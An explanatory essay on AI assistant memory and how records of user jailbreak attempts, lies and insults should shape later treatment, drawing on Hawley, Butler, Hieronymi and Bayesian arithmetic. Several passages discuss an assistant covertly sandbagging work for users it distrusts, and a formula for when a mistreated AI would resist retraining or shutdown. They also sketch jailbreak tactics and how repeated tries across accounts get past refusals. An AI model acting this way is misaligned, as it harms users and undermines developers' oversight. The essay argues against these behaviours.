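# When an AI assistant should remember a user's misconduct

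## What an assistant can remember about a user's misconduct

Early versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began each conversation with no information about any other. Since 2024, the companies behind them have added memory features, which carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Most of these facts are mundane, such as the user's job or diet, but memory features can also store the fact that a user tried to get around the assistant's safeguards, lied to it or abused it. A *misconduct record* is any stored information that a user did one of these things.

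Designers have to decide whether an assistant should keep records of a user's misconduct and how those records should affect its behaviour. Without them, the same user can try the same manipulation again. But keeping them can lead the assistant to penalise someone who was harmless all along or has since changed. At worst, the records lead to a *grievance*, a lasting disposition to treat that person worse than preventing future harm requires.

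### Stateless assistants and persistent memory

A language model does not change as people talk to it. It can use only the parts of a conversation that are in its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, compares this window to human working memory, which holds only a few items at a time.

Even within one conversation, the software around the model provides the continuity. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to build on Claude is stateless by default, so their program has to send the full conversation history with each request. If a user insults the assistant in the third message, the insult is still in the model's input at the fourth because the program has sent it again. The program can also send a history that never happened, since Anthropic lets developers write the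 assistant's earlier replies themselves. The model has no separate memory to check this history against.

When the user opens a new conversation, the program starts an empty transcript. The model's input no longer includes the insult from the earlier conversation, although the provider may still hold a copy. A *stateless assistant* starts every conversation this way, with no record of what the user did before.

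*Persistent memory* changes the input and leaves the model as it was. The software stores text from earlier conversations and places it before the model in later ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for assistants with memory, put the arrangement in a short formula. Let *M* be the store of memories about a user, each of them a sentence such as "the user is vegetarian", and let *q* be the first message of a new conversation. The software builds the prompt

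*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The model then generates its reply from *p* as a whole. The memories usually go into the *system prompt*, a block of text that the model receives ahead of the user's own words.

A memory about a user's misconduct reaches the model the same way as a memory about their diet, and it is only as accurate as the process that wrote it. In the simplest systems, the model receives every stored memory with every request and has to ignore the irrelevant ones itself. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases chosen to be hard, and the models often failed to do this.

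In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He had not asked for a sign, but he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. A note that he had once lied to the assistant could have affected its response in the same way, and that influence might have been harder to notice.

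Some designs are more selective about which records enter a conversation. Claude can search a user's past chats and bring passages into the current one, a technique called retrieval. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the typical trigger as a user's question about an earlier discussion. A record that arrives only by retrieval stays out of most conversations, while one in a standing profile can be present in all of them. Anthropic also gives each *project*, a separate workspace for related chats, its own memory, so what Claude saves in one project does not enter another.

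Users can also choose to chat without memory. Claude offers "incognito" chats, which leave nothing in its memory, and ChatGPT offers temporary chats with an option to exclude existing memories.

How the stored text is created matters as much as how it reaches the model, because hardly anyone asks an assistant to remember that they lied to it. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. In 2026 the company rebuilt the feature around that process.

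Even ChatGPT's older notes seldom came from a user's instruction. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 of these notes from 80 users who had donated their data, and searched the users' messages for wording such as "remember" or "store". They found an explicit request behind only 4% of the notes. The system had written the other 96% on its own initiative, and 52% of all the notes held psychological information, such as wishes, beliefs and emotions. The sample was small, and the search would miss requests worded differently. Still, a system that records a user's fear of failure without being asked could also record the user's misconduct.

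### Three places for a misconduct record

The most visible place for a record of misconduct is the assistant's own memory. In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger prompted ChatGPT to print the memory section of its system prompt and found something close to such a record in his own profile. He published the entries in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. One entry, labeled "Confidence = high", recorded that in early 2024 "the user frequently tested AI-model vulnerabilities". Rehberger probes AI systems for a living, and another part of the profile recorded that he works in AI security and speaks at conferences on the subject. A model that received both parts could put the probing in context. Without the lines about his job, the entry would still have been accurate but would have left a false impression.

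Willison's profile contained a vaguer remark, which classed 9 of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality" with no explanation. The label could refer to rudeness, a muddled question, or a poor answer from ChatGPT itself. Both men got their profiles by asking the model to recite them, a method that sometimes yields invented text, and OpenAI has since replaced the system they examined. Their findings show that an assistant's memory can hold remarks on how a user behaves, but not how often it does so today.

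Users have some control over this kind of record. Claude's memory now consists of short files arranged by topic, which the user can read, edit and delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic keeps certain matters out of these files, including criminal history and anything that violates its rules of use. That exclusion clearly covers the text of a forbidden request, but it is less clear whether it covers a plain statement that the user once made such a request, or that the user lied about a job. ChatGPT shows users a summary that they can correct, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. Users who can edit a record can correct false claims of misconduct, but they can also erase evidence of real misconduct.

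**The provider's account file** is separate from the conversation. The provider's automated systems scan chats for rule violations, and the provider keeps the results with the account. Anthropic, for instance, retains chats that its systems have flagged, along with numerical scores from the software that classified them. In its pure form, an account file never enters the model's input, so the model answers the user as it would anyone else. The provider can still impose sanctions such as warnings or a suspension. The file therefore cannot cause resentment in the model's replies, though the provider may still treat the account unfairly.

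**A separate safety note** is a middle option between the assistant's memory and the account file. The model sees it only when the current conversation makes it relevant. OpenAI introduced such notes as *safety summaries*, which are short, temporary and separate from ordinary memory. It uses them because, as it explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request can look benign by itself but worrying beside something the user wrote in an earlier chat. The summaries so far cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may explore biology and cyber security. Switching off memory in ChatGPT does not switch off these limited safety uses of earlier context.

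The same event can be recorded in more than one of these places, and the records may differ. A user may delete a line from the assistant's memory while the provider's file keeps the flagged chat behind it. The assistant may also save an unflattering note about something the provider's scanners did not count as a breach, so the user's account file stays clean.

### Jailbreak attempts, lies and abuse

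A *jailbreak attempt* is an attempt to make a model give help that its rules forbid. The user may disguise the request as fiction, split it into innocent-looking parts or invent a reason why the rules do not apply. The attempt is evidence that the user wanted the forbidden material, or at least wanted to see whether the model would produce it. Some users intend harm, some are curious, some test systems for a living, as Rehberger does, and some have a legitimate question that the model refused by mistake. Persistence makes curiosity a little less likely as the motive, since curious users often give up after a refusal or two, but professional testers persist too. Whatever the motive, the attempt bears mainly on later requests for similar material, so trying to extract instructions for a weapon does not show how someone will use help with a spreadsheet.

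A lie affects how much weight the user's later statements deserve. Assistants usually can't check who a user is, so an unverified claim to be a nurse or a police officer can change what help they give. If a user has already made one such claim falsely, a second claim that would unlock restricted help deserves less trust than it would from a stranger. The lie doesn't make everything the user writes suspect, since many people who would lie to get past a refusal have no reason to lie about which city they are visiting.

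Lies are also the hardest of the three to establish. Jailbreak attempts and insults are visible in the transcript, but identifying a lie requires comparing the transcript with facts outside it, which the assistant cannot check. A user who claims to be a pharmacist in one conversation and a teacher in the next may have lied, changed jobs, started a role-play or lent the account to a relative. A note that reads "the user lied about their profession" records a conclusion that may be based on nothing more than two inconsistent sentences.

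Abuse covers insults, threats and degrading messages aimed at the assistant. It may indicate that the user will be abusive again, especially after another refusal. But it is very weak evidence of dangerous intentions, because people swear at software when it frustrates them, and a wrongly refused user has more reason than most to be frustrated. A person with a harmful plan also has good reason to stay polite. A user having called the assistant useless is therefore not a good reason for it to become more guarded about chemistry.

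One conversation can contain a jailbreak attempt, a lie and an insult. A record that merges them into a single label, such as "hostile and deceptive user", no longer shows which later requests each one is relevant to.

### A user in March and April

In an invented case, a user asks an assistant in March for information about making a hazardous chemical, which the assistant's rules forbid it to give. The assistant refuses. The user then falsely claims to be an industrial chemist who needs the information for work. The assistant refuses again, and the user tries several more times, presenting the request as part of a safety manual and then as a scene in a novel. After the last refusal the user insults the assistant and leaves.

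In April, the assistant gets a request from the same account for help with a cover letter for a warehouse job. A few days later, it gets a question from that account about which cleaning products are dangerous to store near each other.

In the case as described, the user lied about being a chemist, but the assistant in March had only the user's word, and an honest chemist could have typed the same sentence. The description also leaves open why the user wanted the information and whether the same person was at the keyboard in March and April.

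A stateless assistant treats both April requests as if they came from a stranger. It helps with the letter and probably answers the storage question, since the answer is ordinary household safety advice. If the user instead repeats the March request under a new false profession, the assistant has no way to know that anyone has tried this before.

If the assistant keeps a note about the March conversation in its own memory, the model may see it while drafting the cover letter. The note is about a lie the user told about their working life, so it looks related to the letter. The model might doubt the employment history or add an unrequested reminder about honesty. But the user isn't describing their past jobs to get help the assistant would otherwise refuse, and an employer can check those jobs.

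If the record is only in the provider's account file, and the account is still open, the model drafts the letter and answers the question about storing cleaning products as it would for anyone. With a separate safety note, the model should draft the letter with no knowledge of March, and the note would affect, if anything, only its answer to the storage question. That question is ambiguous because it could come from a parent clearing out a cupboard or from someone still looking for what the assistant refused to give in March.

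## What separates adjusted trust from a grievance

An assistant with a note about the March conversation can reasonably treat the same user a little differently in April. *Trust calibration* means matching how far the assistant relies on a user to the evidence about that user. A grievance goes further, but it can start from the same note and lead to the same refusal, so a reviewer needs a way to tell the two apart. Philosophers have long studied this problem in humans, in work on distrust, resentment and forgiveness. Much of what they found applies to conduct as well as to feelings, so a reviewer can use it without first deciding whether an assistant feels anything.

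### Not relying on someone and distrusting them

The philosopher Katherine Hawley distinguished distrusting someone from simply not relying on them. On her account, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and still not rely on them to meet it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of someone who doesn't rely on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week. It would be strange, even cruel, to say that they distrust those friends, who never undertook to buy it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that Hawley rejects other philosophers' view that trust is tied to the other person's goodwill. Her account suits an assistant better, because an assistant can see what a user has vouched for but can only guess at the user's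 motive.

The difference matters most when the judgement turns out to be wrong. Calling someone untrustworthy attacks their character. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, reports Hawley's point that someone who has wrongly distrusted another person should feel remorse and apologise, while a mistake about reliability normally calls for neither.

An assistant can handle much of the March user's case through non-reliance alone. It cannot check whether anyone is a chemist, so it can decline to unlock restricted help for any user based on an unverified job title, which accuses nobody. Distrust begins when the assistant gives this user's word less weight than a stranger's. Distrust can apply here because a person who claims to be a chemist vouches for the claim. But the assistant is then treating one person as less honest than others, and it could be wrong about them. The designer can avoid that risk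 where a rule for everyone gives the same protection.

### Six conditions

Sometimes a general rule is not enough, and the assistant has to treat one user differently because of what that user did. This is trust calibration if it meets six conditions:

1. It rests on evidence of what the user did.
2. It affects only requests with related risks.
3. It is in proportion to the evidence and to the possible harm.
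4. It aims to prevent harm and not to pay the user back.
5. It gives way to new evidence.
6. It does not extend to other users.

Several of these conditions appear in the work of the eighteenth-century theologian Joseph Butler. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* defends resentment as a natural response to wrongdoing, then lists the ways people abuse it. They imagine an injury or exaggerate a real one, resent someone who hurt them innocently, let their indignation outgrow the offence, or cause pain merely to gratify it. Butler thought that nearly every abuse was accompanied by a settled determination "not to be convinced or set right". He was describing an emotion, but each of these faults also shows in what a person does.

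### The two April requests

The March transcript does not show that the user's claim to be an industrial chemist was false. The user did lie, but a note saying so fails the first condition because the assistant had no grounds for writing it. A note about the user's repeated attempts to get the same information would meet that condition, and it would give the assistant no reason to doubt the employment history in the cover letter. The attempts alone justify some care with the question about storing cleaning products.

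The *scope* of a remembered fact is the set of situations in which it justifies different behaviour. Butler observed that an angry person judges someone's whole character by the one part that offended them. He thought resentment should be limited to that part, since "the other parts of a man's life and character stand just the same". On this view, the storage question is in scope because it concerns a similar hazard, and the cover letter is not.

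D'Cruz raises a difficulty for this division. A homeowner might trust someone with the plumbing but not the wiring, because competence differs from trade to trade. Distrust of someone's intentions extends more easily to other matters. If a person doesn't care whether you get hurt, you have reason to be wary of them in many kinds of dealings. So if the March user wanted to poison somebody, it may seem odd for the assistant to treat them as normal in everything else.

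Part of the answer is that the March conversation is weak evidence of such an intention. But the condition would still apply if the evidence were strong, and another of D'Cruz's examples helps explain why. A financier who has bet that borrowers will default believes they have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to keep it. Yet it sounds wrong to say that he distrusts them, since he profits if they fail. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially a defensive stance towards a threat. The cover letter poses hardly any threat, since the employer can check the user's experience. Even if the assistant correctly believed that the user was malicious, it would have no reason to write a worse letter unless there were a specific link, such as a job that gave access to the chemical from March.

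Even if the storage question is in scope, the assistant still has to decide how cautiously to answer it. Product labels already carry most of the information, so a refusal would protect almost no one, and it might leave a parent keeping bleach next to an acidic cleaner. A proportionate answer names the products to keep apart and warns that some combinations give off toxic gas. If the user then asks how to produce more of the gas, the March record is a reason for the assistant to refuse sooner than it would with a stranger.

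A reviewer can check the purpose of a response by asking whether the assistant would still treat the user worse if the user had no way of doing harm with the help. A careless cover letter fails this check, and so does an unrequested remark about honesty. The storage question leaves more room for judgement. A warning that further attempts could lead to a suspension might prevent some of them, but adding a reproach about March to ordinary safety advice would only express displeasure.

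An assistant that passes this check comes close to what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the *objective attitude*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that resentment responds to another person's lack of good will, while the objective attitude sees the person as someone who needs treatment or management. We take this attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness because we do not read ill will into what they do. It excludes resentment, but the Open University's commentary on Strawson points out that it also makes some kinds of interaction impossible. It can also be insulting when applied to a competent adult.

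The assistant can be cautious without treating the user merely as a risk. It can ask why the user wants to know about storage, say that it is leaving something out, and change its answer if the user's explanation makes sense. It would be much worse to deliberately weaken the answer and present it as its best, because the user wouldn't know that anything was missing and so couldn't respond.

The user's reply can supply the new evidence that the fifth condition requires. For example, a relative may have been using the account in March, or the user may run safety training. But distrust makes such evidence harder to get. In *Featured Philosopher*, D'Cruz (2017) describes an argument by a philosopher named Thomas that the distrust Black people face gradually weakens their capacity to be trustworthy, because few people can live morally without some social affirmation. D'Cruz concludes more generally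 that distrust, irrational or not, tends to confirm itself.

A chat assistant can produce a small version of the same loop, though it lacks that kind of power over a person's character. Suppose it refuses the storage question, and the user really is clearing out a cupboard. The user rephrases the question, explains that there is a toddler in the house, and finally swears at the assistant. Like the March transcript, the new one contains repeated attempts, a personal claim that nobody can verify, and an insult. A system that counts all this as fresh evidence will trust the user even less, though its own refusal caused most of it. The refusal also prevented the assistant from learning what follow-up questions, if any, the user would have asked. To meet the fifth condition, the system has to correct records that prove to be false and discount reactions that its own suspicion provoked.

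Finally, the March conversation is no reason to treat a second account differently if it asks the same storage question, or to doubt other people who say they are chemists. A provider that sees thousands of false claims to be a chemist may decide that the claim should not get anyone extra help. That rule disadvantages honest chemists, but the provider isn't holding any of them responsible for what someone else did. The condition is harder to meet within a single account, since families share accounts and the person who wants the cover letter may never have seen the March conversation.

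### Forgiving a user without trusting them again

Suppose the user opens the April conversation by apologising for the insult and the made-up job. Such an apology is easy to type, and someone who still wanted the forbidden information might well try one. The assistant seems to have to either take a risk by accepting it or hold a grudge by rejecting it.

Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, describes resentment as a protest against a past action that persists as a present threat. A wrong that nobody has acknowledged can be a threat even when no further harm is expected, because it stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way. Resentment is a protest against that claim. When the wrongdoer sincerely apologises, they withdraw their support for the claim, and the protest no longer has a purpose.

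To accept an apology, the victim has to believe that the wrongdoer is sorry now and does not currently intend to do it again, but not that it will never happen again. So, as Hieronymi notes, one can forgive someone and still decline to trust them in similar matters. In the April conversation, the assistant can accept the apology and help warmly with the letter. If the user later claims to be a chemist again, the assistant can still refuse to treat that claim as grounds for releasing anything dangerous, so nothing hazardous depends on whether the apology was sincere.

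Hieronymi also distinguishes forgiveness from other ways resentment can end. With an excuse, the victim learns that the act was less wrong than it seemed, for example because someone else was using the account. A pill might also remove the resentment, but taking it would not count as forgiving, because forgiveness involves a change in how the victim sees the wrong. Deleting a misconduct record is rather like taking the pill. A stateless assistant that greets the March user warmly has not forgiven them, because it has no record of the misconduct. This makes no practical difference for the cover letter. But forgiveness can end any coldness while leaving the caution in place, and deletion removes the grounds for caution too.

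### Can software without feelings bear a grievance?

One might object that a grievance requires someone who feels wronged. Hieronymi's account strengthens this objection, because on her view a resentful person affirms their own worth against an act that denied it. If a language model has no sense of its own worth, it cannot resent an insult in this way. Talk of its grievance may just describe a software fault in human terms.

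This may well be right about resentment, but a grievance, as the term is used here, is about how someone is treated, and that can be unfair without anyone being angry. A housing office might have a note on file that a tenant once shouted at a clerk. Years later, staff who have never met him still put his repairs last because of the note. They feel nothing about him, yet he waits longer, and the delay protects no one. He has good reason to complain, and so does a user who gets a worse cover letter because of an old insult.

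The objection does bear on where a grievance comes from and how to remove it. Butler largely blamed self-love, which he compared to a glass that magnifies other people's faults. An assistant without feelings has no self-love to distort its view, but a mistaken note or an irrelevant memory still can. The model has also learned from human writing, in which deceived characters tend to turn cold, so a note written as a story of betrayal could lead it to continue the story.

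People's anger often fades by itself, but a stored note about misconduct stays the same a year later. An apology or a good argument may also change a person's mind, but somebody usually has to edit the stored text, the instructions or the model to change how an assistant treats someone in future conversations.

### Do real wrongs deserve resentment?

The opposite objection is that assistants could resent people and sometimes should. Butler thought that indignation at cruelty and injustice was useful as well as natural. He argued that fear of other people's resentment restrains people whom principle would not, and that without indignation, compassion for offenders would often prevent their punishment. Hieronymi instead argues that anger at a wrong expresses the judgements that the act was serious, that the victim should not have suffered it, and that we can expect better of the wrongdoer.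 A person who simply stops caring has given up at least one of these judgements.

An assistant that stays equally cheerful through any amount of abuse might seem to have given up all three. The philosopher Jean Hampton called something like this condonation, which she defined, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as accepting "without moral protest" an act that ought to warrant it. It is also reasonable to guess that if people can degrade something that talks like a person and meet no objection, they may come to think such treatment is acceptable elsewhere.

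The best reply is that even justified resentment does not justify conduct that the six conditions rule out. Butler defended resentment but insisted that, because acting on it causes misery, no one should do so except "to produce some greater good". He thought an injured person should feel about the offender as good people with no stake in the matter would, if they had the same accurate view of the fault. He also warned against letting people pass sentence in their own case, since almost everyone overrates the injuries done to them. An assistant that punishes a user for insulting it is passing sentence in its own case, usually with no one there to correct it.

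Protest does not require punishment. Hieronymi points out that we can resent what someone did without wanting them to suffer for it, and that we may want an apology instead. When the March user insults the assistant, it can say at once that the insult is unacceptable. This answers the charge that it condones the insult, and it treats the user as someone who can be expected to behave better, which silently managing the risk would not. A cold reply to the cover letter a month later adds nothing to the protest, and the user would probably not connect it with the insult.

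This reply is easiest to defend if the assistant has no interests of its own, so that repeated abuse does it no lasting harm. If an assistant could be harmed, a verbal protest might not be enough. But measures to stop the abuse would then count as preventing harm, and they would satisfy the fourth condition with no need for retribution.

### Grievance as a safety problem

The case against grievance so far has mostly been about fairness to users, but safety is also a reason to avoid it. An assistant that refuses to give ordinary safety advice to people it distrusts leaves them less safe. If it also drives honest users to rephrase, make excuses and lose their temper, that behavior becomes less useful for identifying the few who intend harm.

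Deliberately poor work is more serious. Suppose an assistant gives worse help to users it has marked as bad, without telling them. A weak cover letter does little damage, but the same disposition in an assistant that writes software or manages someone's files could do much more. It would also be hard to detect, because deliberately bad work looks much like an honest mistake. If the disposition covered anyone who thwarted or deceived the assistant, it might extend to the developers who test it with false scenarios and retrain it. Developers need accurate results from those tests to know whether a system is safe.

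Butler described how one person's resentment tends to produce resentment in its target, which then increases the first person's, so that a slight offence can begin a long exchange of injuries. Sometimes the person originally wronged becomes the worse offender.

A related argument holds that people who mistreat an AI system could give it reasons to be hostile. It has four assumptions:

1. The system has goals or interests that people's treatment of it can set back.
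2. It has information about that treatment when it later decides what to do.
3. It expects the bad treatment to continue if it cooperates.
4. It has some way to resist that might succeed.

If all four hold, the system has a reason to resist the people who treat it badly. It needs no anger for this, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *C* be how well its goals fare if it cooperates, *S* how well they fare if it resists and succeeds, and *F* how well they fare if it resists and fails. Let *p* be the probability that resistance succeeds. As far as its own goals go, resistance is the better choice when

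*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*

In an invented example, *S* is 100 and *F* is 0. If cooperation is worth 50 to the system, resistance is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 50%. If people treat the system so badly that cooperation is worth 10, a chance above 10% is enough. If cooperation is worth no more than failed resistance, any chance of success is enough. Better treatment makes resistance less attractive by raising *C*, while monitoring and security do so by lowering *p*.

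Each assumption is open to doubt. We do not know whether today's assistants have interests, or goals stable enough for this calculation to describe them. Even if they do, an insult in a chat may not set those goals back. Retraining or shutdown is a more plausible threat, so the argument applies better to how developers treat a system than to how users speak to it. The calculation also leaves out any value the system places on honesty or other people's welfare, which might lead it to cooperate even when resistance would serve its other goals.

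The argument also doesn't show that good treatment would be enough. If a system's goals conflict sharply with people's, *S* may be so high that the system does better by resisting, however kindly they treat it. We should also be careful about reading human retaliation into the first step. Butler believed that God had implanted resentment in people as a defence against injury. Language models have no comparable built-in defence, though they have learned from a great deal of text by and about people who do.

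Memory affects the second assumption most directly. That assumption is false for a stateless assistant, which has no record of this user, although its training data may include accounts of how people treat AI systems in general. A long list of insults in memory would give an assistant more material for a grievance than a short note that the user tends to become abusive after refusals, and it would hardly be more useful for the user's next request.

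Even on this argument, past treatment matters only as evidence of what will happen next. If the user has stopped being abusive, an old insult is no reason for the assistant to defend itself. One user's abuse is also very weak evidence of how other users, or the developers, will treat it. A system that turned against people in general because of what a few had done would make the same mistake as one that refused to answer the storage question for any account because of what happened in March.

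## How much a past offence should count

One of the six conditions for trust calibration is that caution should be in proportion to the evidence and the possible harm. Intuition is a poor guide to this because a record of misconduct sounds damning even when most people who have one are harmless. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a record should raise the estimated probability that a user is malicious. Comparing the harms and benefits of answering then shows whether the higher estimate should change the assistant's answer. The figures in both calculations are illustrative. Real figures vary with the product and the request, and a provider would have to estimate them from its own data.

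### What one flag shows

A detailed question about how a pesticide affects the body could be innocent or dangerous. Suppose 1% of the people who send it are malicious, meaning they want the answer in order to hurt someone. Some senders have a *flag*, a record of an earlier attempt to get forbidden help with something similar. Suppose 60% of the malicious senders and 3% of the harmless ones have a flag.

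Out of 10,000 people who send the request, 100 are malicious, and 60 of them have a flag. The other 9,900 are harmless, and 297 of them have a flag. So 357 people have a flag, and 60 of them, or about 17%, are malicious.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse. Writing *M* for "malicious", *N* for "not malicious" and *F* for "has a flag", and reading the upright bar as "given":

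P(*M* | *F*) / P(*N* | *F*) = [P(*M*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*F* | *M*) / P(*F* | *N*)]

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the user is malicious than if the user is not. Here it is 0.60 / 0.03, or 20. This raises the odds that the user is malicious from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

The flag is strong evidence, yet five out of six people who have one are harmless, because harmless people far outnumber malicious ones to begin with. Someone who looks only at the 60% and the 3% can miss this and conclude that a flagged user is probably malicious.

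The starting probability should be the share of malicious users among people who make the same request, not among all users. Far more people have an ordinary reason to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to store together, as the user in the invented case did in April. If only 1 in 1,000 people who ask this are malicious, the same flag raises the probability of malice to about 2%.

A clean record is also evidence. In the pesticide example, 40% of malicious senders have a clean record, against 97% of harmless ones, so a clean record lowers the probability that a sender is malicious from 1% to about 0.4%. But a malicious user can build up a good record deliberately. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of assistants with memory, harmful requests succeeded about 20% of the time after users had planted harmless-looking memories, against 3.1% without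 memory.

### What a second flag adds

Suppose the user has two flags from separate occasions. If the second is independent of the first and has the same ratio of 20, the odds that the user is malicious rise to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. That would justify a good deal of suspicion.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that harmless users with one flag are no more likely than other harmless users to get another, but whatever caused the first flag will often cause a second. A professional tester sets off the provider's filters every week, and a novelist who writes about poisoners may set them off with every chapter. Suppose that 60% of malicious users with one flag get another, and that 20% of harmless users with one flag do too. The second flag then has a ratio of 3, and the probability that the user is malicious rises only to about 38%.

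The difference between 80% and 38% comes entirely from how the two flags are related, which a count of violations doesn't show. A count can mislead even more if it treats one conversation as many events. The March user tried several versions of the same request in one sitting. A scanner might flag each message separately, but if the messages all have the same explanation, the later flags add much less evidence than the first.

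### When a record should change the answer

A higher probability of malice doesn't by itself tell the assistant what to do. That also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *B* the benefit of an answer to a harmless user, and *H* the harm that a malicious user could do with it. On average, answering is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

and refusing is worth nothing. The assistant should therefore refuse when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

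*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

*H* includes only the harm that the answer adds. If a malicious user could read the same thing on a bottle's label, *H* is small, even if the subject is nasty. In the formula, a harmless user who is refused loses only the answer. If a refusal also insults people or sends them to a less careful source, the designer can increase *B* to account for that.

If the harm is nine times the benefit (*H* = 9*B*), the threshold is 10%. The record then changes what the assistant should do, because a stranger who asks about the pesticide has a 1% chance of being malicious, while a user with one flag has a 17% chance. The assistant should answer the stranger but not the flagged user.

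For the cover letter, *H* is zero or close to it, unless the job would give the user a way to hurt someone. When *H* = 0, the threshold is 100%. No probability can exceed that, so no record can justify a refusal.

At the other extreme, if *H* is 999 times *B*, the threshold is 0.1%, and the assistant should refuse everyone who asks, flagged or not. With the figures used here, a single flag turns an answer into a refusal only when the harm is between about 5 and 99 times the benefit. Almost all requests fall below that range, and requests for weapon-making instructions fall above it.

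The assistant usually has options between a full answer and a refusal. It could explain what pesticide poisoning looks like and when to call a doctor, but leave out doses. Suppose this partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit of a full answer and lets a malicious user do a ninth of the harm. With *B* set at 1 and *H* at 9, the options compare as follows.

| User's record | Chance of malice | Value of full answer | Value of partial answer | Best choice |
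|---|---|---|---|---|
| None consulted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 | Full answer |
| One flag | 17% | −0.68 | 0.50 | Partial answer |
| Two related flags | 38% | −2.77 | 0.12 | Partial answer |
| Two independent flags | 80% | −7.02 | −0.64 | Refusal |

Under the two-option formula, the assistant would have refused the user with one flag. With a middle option, that user still gets most of what a harmless person needs. The assistant should tell the user that it has left something out, for the reasons given earlier about deliberately weakened help.

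### Why repeated attempts matter

The assistant should refuse everyone who asks about the chemical that the user asked about in March, so the user's next request of the same kind should fail even if the assistant doesn't remember the earlier attempts. Remembering them may still be useful because models sometimes give help they should refuse, and a user who keeps trying needs only one such mistake.

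Let *s* be the chance that a single try gets the forbidden help. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Suppose *s*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%. The chance of at least one success is then about 5% in five tries and about 63% in 100. If the user spreads the 100 tries over many conversations, a stateless assistant has no record of earlier tries to help it stop later ones. If a record led the assistant or the provider to block every try after the fifth, the chance of at least one success would stay at about 5%.

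A record that only makes the model more careful reduces risk less than a complete block does. Suppose that after five tries the record cuts the chance of success from 1% to 0.2% per try, and the user makes 100 tries in total. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 21%, which is about a third of the original risk but four times the risk with a complete block.

Real tries are not independent. If the model would refuse all similar requests for the same reason, a hundred tries may be hardly more likely to succeed than one. But a user who learns from each refusal may do better with every try. So the 63% is an illustration of how quickly a small weakness can add up, not a prediction.

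Opening new accounts further reduces the benefit of memory. A user who starts a new account after every five tries needs 20 accounts to make 100 tries, and the chance of success is back to 63%. With three accounts, it is 14%. A record tied to an account therefore makes persistence slower and harder but doesn't set a firm limit on it. The record also burdens the wrong people most, because a determined attacker will open another account, while a curious user who tried something once will keep the flagged one.

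Making the model refuse more reliably for everyone avoids both problems. If the chance of success per try falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is only about 10%, whichever accounts they come from. This approach requires no accusations or records. Memory is most useful while the model's refusals are still unreliable, and for requests that are harmless from most people, where a stricter rule for everyone would block too many legitimate users.

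### What makes a flag weaker than it looks

The likelihood ratio of 20 assumed that only 3% of harmless people have a flag. If that figure rises by three points, to 6%, the ratio halves to 10, and the probability of malice for someone with one flag falls from 17% to about 9%. That is just under the 10% threshold in the pesticide example, so the flagged user should get the full answer. If instead the share of malicious users with a flag fell by three points, from 60% to 57%, the probability would fall only from 17% to 16%. Anyone judging how much a flag is worth should therefore look mainly at how harmless people come to have one.

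Harmless users usually make such attempts out of curiosity, to test security, or because the assistant wrongly refused a legitimate question. Among professional testers and similar groups, nearly everyone has made such attempts, so a flag barely helps distinguish malicious users from harmless ones. The more often an assistant refuses harmless people, the more of them will rephrase their questions and get flagged, which raises the 3% figure.

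The sender may also not be the person who earned the flag. Suppose four people use a family account equally, one of them earned the flag, and the new request gives no hint of who is writing. There is a one-in-four chance that the sender is the flagged person, in which case the chance of malice is 17%. Otherwise it is still 1%, so the overall chance is about 5%. If an account was stolen, the owner may have a flag for something the thief did. A provider that knows when the theft took place can discount what happened while the thief had control.

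Finally, the user may have done nothing wrong. A *false flag* is a misconduct record for an innocent user. A scanner might create one by misreading a joke or a chemistry lesson, for example. Even an accurate scanner can produce many false flags when most users are harmless. Among the 10,000 senders in the example, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users produces 99 false flags, more than the 60 flags on malicious users.

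Flags can still be useful evidence. The ratio may be well above 20 for a flag on a precise, repeated request for the same dangerous material from an account with one user, but not much above 1 for an isolated flag from a scanner that often misfires. Old flags are usually weaker than recent ones. If the assistant's memory records strong and weak flags with the same word, the assistant can't weigh them differently.

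### What lies and insults add

Unlike a jailbreak attempt, a lie affects the estimate mainly by changing how much weight the user's next claim deserves. Suppose someone asks about overdoses and says they are a nurse. If half of the real nurses who ask this question mention their job, and 5% of the other people who ask falsely claim to be nurses, a nurse is ten times as likely to make the claim as anyone else. The claim is therefore useful evidence, even though the assistant can't check it.

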